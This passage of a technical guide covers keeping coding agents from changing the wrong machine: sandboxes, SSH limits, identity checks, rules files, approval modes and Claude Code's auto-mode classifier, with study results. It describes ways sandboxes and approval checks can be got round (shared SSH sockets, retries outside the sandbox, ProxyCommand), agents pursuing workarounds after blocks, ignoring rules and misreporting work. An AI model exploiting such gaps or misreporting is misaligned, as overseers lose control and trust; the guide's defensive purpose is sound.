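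Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents Claude from retrying a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, which is particularly useful against wrong-target errors. If the option is left on, a person or a second model normally reviews each request to retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Suppose a user has allowed `crontab` commands in the past, and the agent, believing it is on db-prod, tries to install the job on the laptop. The sandbox blocks the attempt, the agent retries outside it, and the job goes into the laptop's crontab without a prompt.

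A similar profile for Codex, adapted from OpenAI's *Permissions*, goes in `~/.codex/config.toml`:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-only"

[permissions.project-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

`:minimal` stands for the system files that common tools need. The network stays off because the profile doesn't turn it on. These profiles were still in beta in July 2026, and Codex ignores them if an older `sandbox_mode` setting is present.

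### Sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and hosted workspaces

Sandboxing individual commands is the lightest option. The alternatives put the whole harness, including its file tools and MCP servers, inside one boundary. The effort estimates in this table come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and apply to Claude Code.

| Boundary | What it protects | Effort to set up | Mistakes that get through |
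|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Files outside the project, and network addresses not on the list | Minimal to low | Deletions inside the project, and anything the harness runs outside the sandbox |
| Container | The host's files, except folders the user shares | Medium to high | Changes to shared folders, and use of any credential inside the container |
| Virtual machine | The same, and the host's operating system kernel | High | The same as for a container |
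| Hosted workspace | Everything on the user's own machine | Almost none, but it needs a subscription | Changes to code repositories and services the workspace can reach |

Anthropic's sandbox runtime falls between the first two rows. It is a separate program that applies the operating-system sandbox to all of Claude Code. It takes little effort to set up but is still a preview.

Inside a virtual machine, an agent can have administrator rights without endangering the laptop. It can install packages, change system settings and run its own containers, and if it breaks something, the user can discard the machine. This is more useful for preventing mistakes than the virtual machine's separate kernel, which mainly protects against attempts to break out, something mistaken commands rarely involve. Docker Sandboxes reduce the setup work by supplying a small ready-made virtual machine.

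Hosted workspaces separate the agent most completely from the user's files and keys. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issue a more limited credential inside it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can use the network and stored secrets while it installs a project's dependencies, but it removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work.

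All four boundaries share a weakness because the agent must be able to change something to be useful. A sandboxed agent can edit a deployment script in the project, which the user later runs with full rights. Harnesses protect some such files, including their own settings and Git hooks, but they can't recognise every file that someone will later execute. A user can also undo a container's protection by sharing too much with it. Sharing `/var/run/docker.sock`, which people do so that a container can start other containers, in effect gives the agent control of the host.

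If the agent writes the backup job into the wrong crontab inside a container or virtual machine, the laptop is unharmed, but db-prod still has no backup. An operating-system sandbox would have produced an error instead.

### What happens beyond an SSH connection

A local sandbox can't limit what an agent does on another machine. When an agent on a laptop runs `ssh db-prod "..."`, the laptop's sandbox applies to the `ssh` program. But db-prod's SSH server starts the quoted commands, and the laptop's operating system can't control them. If the connection succeeds and the server accepts the key, the agent can do whatever its account on db-prod allows.

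With Claude Code's sandbox on, the backup task fails at first because `ssh` can't connect. Users usually fix this by adding `ssh *` to a setting called `excludedCommands`, which makes matching commands run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. But Anthropic requires every command in a line to match an entry in that setting before the line can run outside the sandbox. The faulty line `ssh db-prod crontab -l | { cat; echo '...'; } | crontab -` contains other commands as well, so all of it should stay in the sandbox and fail.

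The exception doesn't distinguish between the correct remote command and most of the faulty ones, though. With `ssh *` excluded, the agent can:

- install the job on db-stage
- put it in root's crontab on db-prod
- erase the `backup` account's other jobs

Writing the exception as `ssh db-prod *` makes a direct login to db-stage fail, but it has no effect on the other two mistakes. It also doesn't stop the agent from logging in to db-stage from db-prod, if db-prod has a key for db-stage.

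In Codex, turning on `network_access` without turning on the network proxy gives commands unrestricted access to both servers. With the proxy on, Codex blocks private addresses, which office servers often have, unless the user lists them. Docker Sandboxes send SSH traffic through a proxy on the host, so a rule can permit db-prod and refuse db-stage. Docker's instructions for allowing SSH describe this kind of rule. Once the agent reaches a permitted host, the restricted key from the previous section limits what it can do there.

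MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, guidance from the university's computer science laboratory, describes how an agent on a user's laptop can reach the laboratory's servers. The servers require a second login factor, which an agent can't provide, so users open a connection by hand before starting the agent and leave it open. Every later connection reuses it through a socket, a special file that two programs use to exchange data, even when the connection is to a different host. The agent never has to provide the second factor, so the factor no longer limits which of the laboratory's servers the agent can use.

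Sharing SSH connections may also get around a sandbox's network limit. An `ssh` command that reuses an open connection sends its data only to a local socket, and a process outside the sandbox sends that data over the network. On Linux, Claude Code blocks such sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter. Without the filter, a sandboxed `ssh` could probably reach every host that the open connection serves. Anyone who shares SSH connections should test whether this is possible on their machine.

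Running the harness on db-prod, so that its sandbox is on the server, wouldn't solve the problem either. A sandbox that confines changes to a project folder would also block the one change the task requires, because the `backup` account's crontab is in a system directory.

### What strict limits cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much such limits interfere with an agent's work. They tested twelve models, each in one harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for 9,612 scored runs in all.

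At the first level, the agent ran as root, with open network access and a writable disk. The second level removed only its administrator rights. At the strictest level, the agent could reach only 205 sites for developers, could write only to the working folder, temporary folders and its harness's folders, and could not regain root. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out from ordinary system errors.

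Under the strictest policy, all twelve pairs completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The loss of success ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the rise in spending from 16.0 to 167.3%. The extremes belong to three models:

| Model and harness | Change in success, in points | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | −18.3 | +21.4% |
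| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | −18.0 | +16.0% |

Grok's success rate fell the least under the limits, but maintaining it cost the most. One pass through the benchmark cost $46.20 without limits and $123.49 with them, compared with $13.28 and $15.41 for Luna. Each task was attempted only three times, so small differences between models mean little, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

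Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy. One needed a file from a site that wasn't on the list. The other six required a change to a system directory, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin` or putting a web server's configuration under `/etc`. Much of server administration consists of changes like these, and a disposable virtual machine or a narrow credential suits that work better than a strict sandbox on the server.

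The researchers confirmed that the other 82 tasks were still possible by finding or writing a solution that obeyed the limits. On those tasks, the runs ended as follows:

| Policy level | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

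About three quarters of the loss appeared when the agents lost administrator rights. The file and network limits added little, although some tasks they would have blocked had probably already failed. A developer's agent on a laptop normally runs as an ordinary user already, so sandboxing it may cause a smaller loss than these figures suggest.

The agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times each with and without limits, and the limits roughly tripled the typical cost. The success rate stayed at 84% in one task and fell from 90% to 29% in the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code or substituting other data for a blocked download. Chen and colleagues similarly found that blocked agents keep working long after they have enough evidence to ask for help.

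An agent that keeps retrying after a refusal can cause further problems. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections, compared with 1.4 refusals in runs that hit the privilege limit. Refusals inside a sandbox do no harm, but repeated failed logins to a real server can. MIT CSAIL blocks a machine's address after repeated failed logins. The first block lasts two minutes, and each later block lasts twice as long as the one before. If several people share the address, one agent can lock them all out.

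Some workarounds also produced results that only the agent could use. One task required the agents to install a statistics package and run an analysis. The numbers were right in nearly every run, but the agents had installed the package in a private folder, so it wasn't available in a new session. For five tasks, the researchers broadened the benchmark's checks to accept programs installed in unusual places. This raised success on one task from 0% to 80.6%, so the headline losses, which use the original checks, are slightly too high.

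An administrator can run a task's normal procedure once under the planned limits to see whether an agent is likely to struggle with the task. The benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy for 50 of the 82 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its level without limits. If the normal procedure fails, telling the agent about the limit and the permitted alternative might save it from searching for one, though this experiment didn't test that.

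Davidovich and colleagues note that they measured the downsides of the limits, not how well the limits protect anything. No comparable experiment has measured how many wrong-target errors a sandbox prevents. The case for using one rests on how it works and on incidents it would clearly have limited, such as the deleted home directories.

### Testing the limits before use

It can be hard to notice that a sandbox isn't running, because permitted commands behave the same way with or without it. If a sandbox component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, but the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Anthropic's sandbox runtime starts even if its settings file doesn't exist, and applies built-in limits in place of the user's. By contrast, OpenAI says that Codex on a Mac won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

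Davidovich and colleagues tested their limits before every run. They tried each forbidden operation and then several ways around the limits, such as nested shells and connections to bare numeric addresses. They also confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If any required check failed, they discarded the machine and started a new one. This script does something similar for the laptop in the backup example:

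```sh
#!/bin/sh
bad=0
refused() { if sh -c "$1" >/dev/null 2>&1; then echo "NOT BLOCKED: $1"; bad=1; fi; }
works()   { if ! sh -c "$1" >/dev/null 2>&1; then echo "BROKEN: $1"; bad=1; fi; }

refused 'touch ~/probe && rm ~/probe'
refused 'cat ~/.pgpass'
refused 'sudo -n true'
refused 'ssh -o BatchMode=yes -o ConnectTimeout=5 db-stage true'
refused 'curl -f -m 5 https://example.com'
refused 'curl -f -m 5 --noproxy "*" https://example.com'
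works   'touch probe && rm probe'
exit $bad
```

The second `curl` line tries to bypass the proxy. Each test runs in a new shell, which also checks that child processes inherit the limits. The tests leave out `crontab` because a careless test could erase the laptop's scheduled jobs if the sandbox isn't working.

The user should first run the script outside the sandbox, where every forbidden operation should appear as `NOT BLOCKED`. If one doesn't, its failure inside the sandbox proves nothing, because db-stage may simply be switched off. (`sudo -n` is an exception, since it also fails on a laptop that asks for a password.)

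OpenAI provides a command for running a program under Codex's sandbox without starting an agent. On Linux, with the profile above and the June 2026 syntax, this line starts Codex only if every check passes:

```
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile project-only ./check-limits && codex
```

In Claude Code, the agent has to run the script, because commands the user types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. During the test, the user should decline any request to allow a site or to retry outside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't cover the file-reading tool, so that tool needs a separate check. The user can put a file with invented contents in `~/.ssh` and ask the agent to read it. Testing with a real key would send it to the model's provider if the limit failed.

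The checks are worth repeating after every harness update. Between August and October 2026, for example, Anthropic changed whether a project's settings could override a user's ban on retrying commands outside the sandbox.

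## Naming the target and checking it before and after a change

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit which targets an agent can reach, but it can still choose the wrong one. For example, an agent using the user's own login to db-prod can write to several accounts' crontabs, only one of which is the right target. The procedure below deals with these errors.

| Step | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
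| Name the target | State the exact host, account and object in the request | A controlled benchmark measured the effect |
| Pass it explicitly | Repeat the target in every command | Engineering judgment |
| Check identity | Compare the machine's name, account and time zone with expected values, and stop on a mismatch | Engineering judgment |
| Dry run | Print the change without making it | Engineering judgment |
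| Make the change | Repeat the identity check in the same remote call | A small study measured the shorter delay, but not the errors avoided |
| Read back | Inspect the target over a fresh connection | A simulation measured the effect on repeated actions |

The steps based on judgment are mostly old habits of system administrators. They follow from how wrong-target errors arise, but no published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure with an agent.

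### Naming the target

In UnderSpecBench, agents hit the wrong target far less often when the request named it exactly, and Ji and colleagues call this "the cheapest lever a user controls". For a user in New York, a better version of "set up the nightly backup" would be:

> Add one job to the `backup` account's crontab on db-prod. It should run `/usr/local/bin/backup-db` every day at 02:00 New York time. Keep all existing lines, and change nothing on db-stage or this laptop. If the host, account or time zone differs from this, stop and tell me.

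The last sentence tells the agent that doing nothing is acceptable. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment with already-fixed bugs, a similar instruction made agents more likely to leave the code alone.

The agent should then repeat the target in each command, because a default can change between one command and the next. Most programs have an option for this, and many can also report which system they reached:

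| System | Naming the target | Printing the target reached |
|---|---|---|
| SSH host | `ssh db-prod '...'` | `hostname; id -un`, inside the quotation marks |
| PostgreSQL | `psql -h db-prod -U backup_prod -d sales` | `SELECT inet_server_addr(), current_user, current_database();` |
| Amazon's cloud | `aws --profile staging ...` | `aws --profile staging sts get-caller-identity` |
| Kubernetes | `kubectl --context staging -n web ...` | `kubectl --context staging cluster-info` |

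An explicit name can still lead to the wrong machine if it is an outdated alias. Without connecting, `ssh -G db-prod` prints the address, account and port that the SSH configuration gives the alias, so the user can check them before the first login.

A wrapper script can require an explicit target. *remote-run*, a 255-line tool for running long jobs on other machines, takes the host as a required argument, so a forgotten setting can't determine where a job runs.

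### Checking and changing in one call

The hostname check belongs in the same remote call as the change. If an agent runs `ssh db-prod hostname` and then installs the job with a separate command, the second command can reach a different machine if the agent leaves out `ssh` or the harness misroutes it, as Cursor did.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a related problem, in which something changes between an agent's check and its next action. Combining the check and the action into one tool call cut the average delay between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They measured this in one simulated environment and didn't count how many mistakes the change prevented. In ordinary use the delay can be much longer, for instance while the agent waits for a person to approve the action.

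The following script checks the target and changes it in one call. It assumes that the agent still has the user's login and can use `sudo` on db-prod without a password.

```sh
#!/bin/sh
# add-job.sh: runs on the server, with "plan" or "apply" as its argument
main() {
    set -eu
    expected='db-prod backup America/New_York'
    job='0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db'

    actual="$(hostname) $(id -un) $(timedatectl show -p Timezone --value)"
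    if [ "$actual" != "$expected" ]; then
        echo "STOP: expected $expected, got $actual"; exit 3
    fi

    table=$(crontab -l)
    if printf '%s\n' "$table" | grep -F /usr/local/bin/backup-db; then
        echo "STOP: this table already has a backup job"; exit 4
    fi

    case "$1" in
        plan)  echo "Would add on $actual: $job" ;;
        apply) printf '%s\n%s\n' "$table" "$job" | crontab -
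               echo "Added on $actual: $job" ;;
        *)     exit 2 ;;
    esac
}
main "$@"
```

The agent runs it from the laptop:

```sh
ssh db-prod 'sudo -n -u backup crontab -l' > before
ssh db-prod 'sudo -n -u backup sh -s plan'  < add-job.sh
ssh db-prod 'sudo -n -u backup sh -s apply' < add-job.sh
ssh -S none db-prod 'hostname >&2; sudo -n -u backup crontab -l' > after
diff before after
```

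If the alias leads to db-stage, the script prints `STOP: expected db-prod backup America/New_York, got db-stage backup America/New_York` and changes nothing. It also stops in most containers because they have their own host names. Like the restricted-key script, it exits if `crontab -l` fails, which also happens when the account has no table yet. In that case, the user has to confirm that the account should have no table.

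The user should supply the `expected` line, or at least read it before the script runs. If an agent logs in to db-stage, runs `hostname` and copies the output into the script, the check will pass on db-stage even if the user meant a different host.

Sending the script as input avoids the quoting mistake described earlier. *remote-run* also sends a script, because a quoted command would have to pass intact through four layers of shell in its design. Wrapping everything in `main` makes the server's shell read the whole script before it runs any of it, so a connection that drops during the transfer can't leave the change half done.

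The identity check has gaps. A retired server may still be named db-prod. Its `/etc/machine-id`, a random identifier that Linux creates at installation, will differ from the current server's unless one is a clone of the other. In some versions of cron, a `CRON_TZ` line in the crontab overrides the host's time zone. The script also doesn't check which database `backup-db` will contact.

### What a dry run can show

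The `plan` argument exists because `crontab` has no option that shows how a table would change. Many other programs have their own dry run, such as `rsync --dry-run` or `terraform plan`. The dry run's output should include the host or account, since a dry run on db-stage looks as plausible as one on db-prod. The user should also check that the preview is harmless, because a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database structure emptied a developer's database.

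A harness can also check a command's form before running it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker that looks for broken syntax, missing programs and options that a program doesn't have. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for syntax and missing programs alone caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, so the catch rate for agents' real mistakes may differ. Such a check can't detect a wrong target, because the line that installs the backup job is valid on all three machines.

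In Althoubi's tests, file edits that specified line numbers changed the wrong lines without producing an error in 99.1% of cases after the file had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either worked or failed with an error, as long as the program rejected text that appeared more than once. An agent removing an old cron job should therefore identify it by its full text, not its line number.

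### Reading back the result

The last two commands in the sequence above read the table again and compare it with the earlier copy. `-S none` makes SSH open a new connection even if the user normally has connection sharing turned on. `diff` should show one added line and return exit code 1, because the files differ. Agents sometimes misreport their work, so the user should check this output as well as the agent's summary.

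Printing the host name with every read-back also lets an agent tell an empty table from a broken connection, because the host name appears only if the connection works.

Reading back is most useful when a command's outcome is unclear. If the connection drops just after `apply`, the job may or may not be in the table, and an agent that retries can install it twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana simulated this kind of fault in two office workflows. At the highest fault level, agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. When a wrapper checked the state before each retry, agents repeated an action in 20% of runs on both tasks.

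The size of that improvement is uncertain because the comparison used one small model and 25 runs per condition, and its prompt told the unprotected agents to retry without checking, which a current agent might not do. But in a separate run, a version that checked and never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, which suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. In the backup script, the test for an existing job makes a second `apply` harmless.

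The next step is to look for stray copies of the job on all three machines:

```sh
for h in db-prod db-stage; do
    ssh -S none "$h" 'hostname; sudo -n grep -rF backup-db /etc/cron* /var/spool/cron'
done
hostname; sudo grep -rF backup-db /etc/cron* /var/spool/cron
```

This searches every account's table, not just `backup`'s. (On a Mac, the tables are in `/usr/lib/cron/tabs`.) Any new match is a mistake, except the line added on db-prod. The search doesn't cover systemd timers, containers or the agent's own scheduler, so the user should check those separately. An agent with no credential for db-stage can't search there, but with the same access it couldn't have left a job there either.

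The user should then have the job run once, at a quiet time, under conditions close to cron's:

```sh
ssh db-prod 'sudo -n -u backup env -i HOME=/var/backups LOGNAME=backup PATH=/usr/bin:/bin /usr/local/bin/backup-db'
```

`env -i` removes inherited variables, which might otherwise let the script succeed now and fail at 02:00. This test run also omits variables set in the crontab, such as a stray `PGHOST`, so someone has to check the crontab for those. The first scheduled run is worth checking too.

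The last check is to restore the backup, because a finished file may still be unusable. If the script uses PostgreSQL's `pg_dump`, the user can load a custom-format file with `pg_restore` into a new, empty database and look for a recent order from a real customer. If the script has been backing up db-stage by mistake, that order will be missing, because the customers in db-stage are invented. The user needs to be as careful about the target of the restore as about the target of the original change, and probably more so. The command should name the empty database and leave out `--clean`, which deletes existing objects first. db-stage may be the wrong place for the new database, because the restored copy contains real customers' data.

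### Written rules and enforced checks

A user can also put the procedure in a project rules file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads at the start of a session, but the model might not follow it.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 2,053 instructions from real rules files with the code that agents later committed. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The figures for single instructions are rough, because half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and nearly three in ten of the compliance-checking programs that the researchers sampled were faulty. The split remained among instructions that applied to at least five commits. A user who sees an agent obey several rules therefore can't assume that it obeys the rest.

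That study could only cover instructions that leave a trace in the code, and an instruction to run `hostname` before each change doesn't. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) is more relevant. It tested whether four agents followed open-source projects' policies for AI-written code. Agents sometimes followed a rule that added a step: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 verified its work as required in 42% of runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 54%. Without extra help, none of them followed a rule to refuse the task or hand it to a person. They opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so they would probably follow the rules more often if the harness loaded the file automatically. Even then, an agent told to check the host name and stop if it's wrong might run the check but fail to stop, because stopping is similar to refusing the task.

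Rules also fail when the agent doesn't have the facts to apply them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organization's rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases, but the agents still didn't know the details that made a particular action a violation. Similarly, the rule "never experiment on production" is little use to an agent that doesn't know db-prod is the production server. A rules file is a good place for such facts, including each server's purpose and time zone. It is also a good place for preferences that no program can test, such as asking before choosing between two reasonable schedules.

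A rule that a program can test is better enforced in code than in a prompt. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) ran a business agent with its rules only in the prompt, and again with checks in the surrounding program. Thirty violations got through with the prompt alone and none with the checks, which caused no loss of useful output in 120 runs. An external filter also stopped every violation, but it blocked so much else that only 88 of the 120 runs remained useful. A check that stops the backup job should therefore print what it expected and what it found, so that the agent or the user can correct the problem.

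Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, reached a similar conclusion from a small test in which a filter blocked every forbidden request while a rules file worked only as advice. However, an error in the run script prevented a proper comparison of the two. The test also showed that a written rule can do harm, since one agent applied a rule about repeated requests more strictly than the task required and lost about a third of its score. Three other agents read the same rule without trouble.

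As long as the agent can run `ssh db-prod` itself, using `add-job.sh` is only a convention, because the agent can skip the script or edit its `expected` line. An administrator can enforce the same tests by moving them into the script behind a restricted key. For a single job, the convention and a careful read-back are usually enough, unless the change can't be undone.

### Existing designs

*RCAC MCP Servers*, from Purdue University's computing centre (RCAC), describes `rcac-mcp`, a program on the user's computer that gives an agent defined operations on a cluster, such as `sbatch` to submit a job and `myquota` to check storage. The user sets the cluster once in a configuration file with `--ssh-host`, and the program sends every remote operation there, so an operation can't run on the user's computer by mistake if the login is lost. The agent in Warp, a terminal program that Purdue also supports,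 instead works in whatever session the user has open.

Purdue's tools also include a general `run_command`, so even on the right host, the agent can still make any mistake the user could. In *Hello Computer*, a talk about the design, Lentner (2026) acknowledges that agents have the "same UID, same SSH, same blast radius" as the user. A stricter version for db-prod would offer one operation for adding the backup job and no general shell. The programs are prototypes, and Purdue hasn't published error rates for them.

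Claude Science, an Anthropic application that can run computing jobs on remote machines, relies more on the user. According to Anthropic, the user chooses a host from the SSH configuration, and the application runs a probe that records the host's processors, memory, storage and job scheduler. It saves the results as notes, which Claude reads before the first job and the user can edit. The probe can't detect whether a machine is in production, so the user has to add that. Claude also updates the notes as it works, so they are a poor source of expected values for an identity check. Before a job runs, the application shows a card with the command and the question "Run this job on <host>?" This lets the user check the host's name before anything runs, unless they have already approved such jobs for the whole project or for all projects.

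Anthropic's desktop app enforces a host allow-list for remote sessions. The app compares the host's alias and address with the list, and it normally also requires the server's SSH key to be on the user's computer already, which guards against a different machine at a familiar address. If the user reaches a host through a `ProxyCommand`, a helper program that makes the connection, the app skips the key check and doesn't inspect where the helper connects. Anthropic notes that the list limits only the app, so a command in an ordinary terminal can still reach any server.

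The oldest of these designs, Debian's `molly-guard`, is for people. It replaces the commands that shut down or restart a Linux machine. When someone runs one of them over SSH, `molly-guard` asks for the machine's host name and continues only if the answer is correct. An administrator who is on db-prod but believes they are on db-stage will type "db-stage", and db-prod will stay up. `molly-guard` also runs any checks the administrator has put in a particular folder, and cancels the command if one fails.

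The hostname prompt works less well for an agent. Debian's package description mentions the prompt only for interactive use, so `ssh db-prod reboot` may not trigger it. An agent that does get the prompt can run `hostname` and type the result, which passes the check even on the wrong machine. A person would type the name of the machine they meant to reboot, so a check for an agent needs to get that name from the user.

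## Choosing which actions need approval

A person can stop a command that is about to run on the wrong machine, but only if the harness pauses to ask and the person reads the request. If the harness asks about every command, most requests are for harmless commands, and people stop reading them. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval and how the rest are allowed or blocked.

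A harness can ask a person to approve every action. It can follow fixed rules, such as allowing `npm test` and refusing `git push`. It can send each action to an automatic approver, usually a second model, or it can run everything without approval. Most people end up using a mixture of these.

Rules are quick and predictable, and the model's justification for a command doesn't affect the result. But they match only the command's text, so allowing every command that starts with `python` lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

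Running without approval doesn't have to mean running without limits. With the option `--ask-for-approval never`, Codex never asks, but its sandbox still applies.

### Current modes and defaults

This table combines Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with OpenAI's documentation for Codex.

| Mode | What runs without a question | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading | The user |
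| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits, and commands such as `mv` and `rm` inside the project | The user |
| Claude Code, `plan` | Reading, and exploratory commands that a second model approves | The user, who approves the plan |
| Claude Code, `auto` | Reading and most edits inside the project | A second model |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Reading, and whatever the user's rules allow | Nobody; Claude Code refuses it |
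| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Nobody |
| Codex, Ask for approval | Work inside the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox | A second model |
| Codex, Full access | Everything | Nobody |

As of late November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Until August they started in Manual, so many older guides describe prompts that a new user won't see. Unattended runs launched with `claude -p` still start in Manual. Nobody is there to answer prompts, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or a script has approved it in advance.

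Codex starts in Ask for approval mode. In the desktop app, users must turn on Auto-review or Full access in the settings before they can select it.

Claude Code doesn't let allow rules approve an `rm` command if it detects that the command would delete a home directory or another critical folder. In auto mode, it shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This should catch `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and doesn't cover deletion by other programs.

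### Approval fatigue

People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The usual evidence comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure shows that people are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't affected by fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from OpenAI's own staff. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were bad and counting how many of the bad ones people refused.

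In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through each tester's coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they probably read the prompts less carefully than an administrator of a production server would. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. The decline over a session is more persuasive than the 13.6% figure, although people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

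Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model rated the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

People's attention also depends on what they are approving. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably rejected many of those plans because they wanted a better one, not because they saw a danger, but the rejections do suggest that people read plans. People are likely to think more carefully about a single request to approve a whole change than about ten requests to approve its parts.

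Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic's August figures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another agent with no sandbox and no approvals.

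### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows reading and most file edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else, including shell commands that change something, to a second model called the classifier. Claude Code suspends broad allow rules such as `Bash(python*)` in this mode because they would let commands skip the classifier.

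Anthropic describes a two-stage classifier that decides whether to block an agent's actions. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to favor blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

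The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

When the classifier was tested on real overeager actions, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's August post doesn't include a repeat of that test. The post reports that improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, but those attacks are deliberately malicious, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches honest mistakes.

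The wording of the backup request affects the classifier as well as the agent. Anthropic lists cron jobs among the changes that auto mode blocks by default, because an intruder could use one to keep access to a machine. A user's approval can lift many such blocks, but only if it names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Set up the nightly backup" may not be enough, but a request that gives the host, the account and the exact cron line probably is.

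The classifier also treats an instruction such as "change nothing on db-stage or this laptop" as a reason to block an action. It rereads the conversation at each check, so a deny rule lasts longer than an instruction, which can be lost if Claude Code condenses the conversation.

Auto mode also has a drawback for vague requests, because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Claude still asks if the user's prompt calls for it, so a user who wants the agent to ask about an unclear host should say so in the request.

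When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, the request was for read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it because the role didn't match the request.

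### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) gave auto mode a much harder test. Its requests are similar to those in UnderSpecBench, which had the same lead author. The user's aim is clear, but the request doesn't specify the exact target, the possible damage or the risk. The 128 prompts led to 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each action with the correct one.

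Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code doesn't send to the classifier. For instance, when the proper command-line tool was missing, agents edited the files that recorded a system's state instead. Agents did this most often in cleanup tasks, where auto mode let through 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped.

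Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Its decisions on these requests were therefore almost unrelated to whether the action was within scope.

Ji and colleagues point out that their prompts differ from ordinary use, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier's model and rules since April, so the current version may do better.

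### What the approver can read

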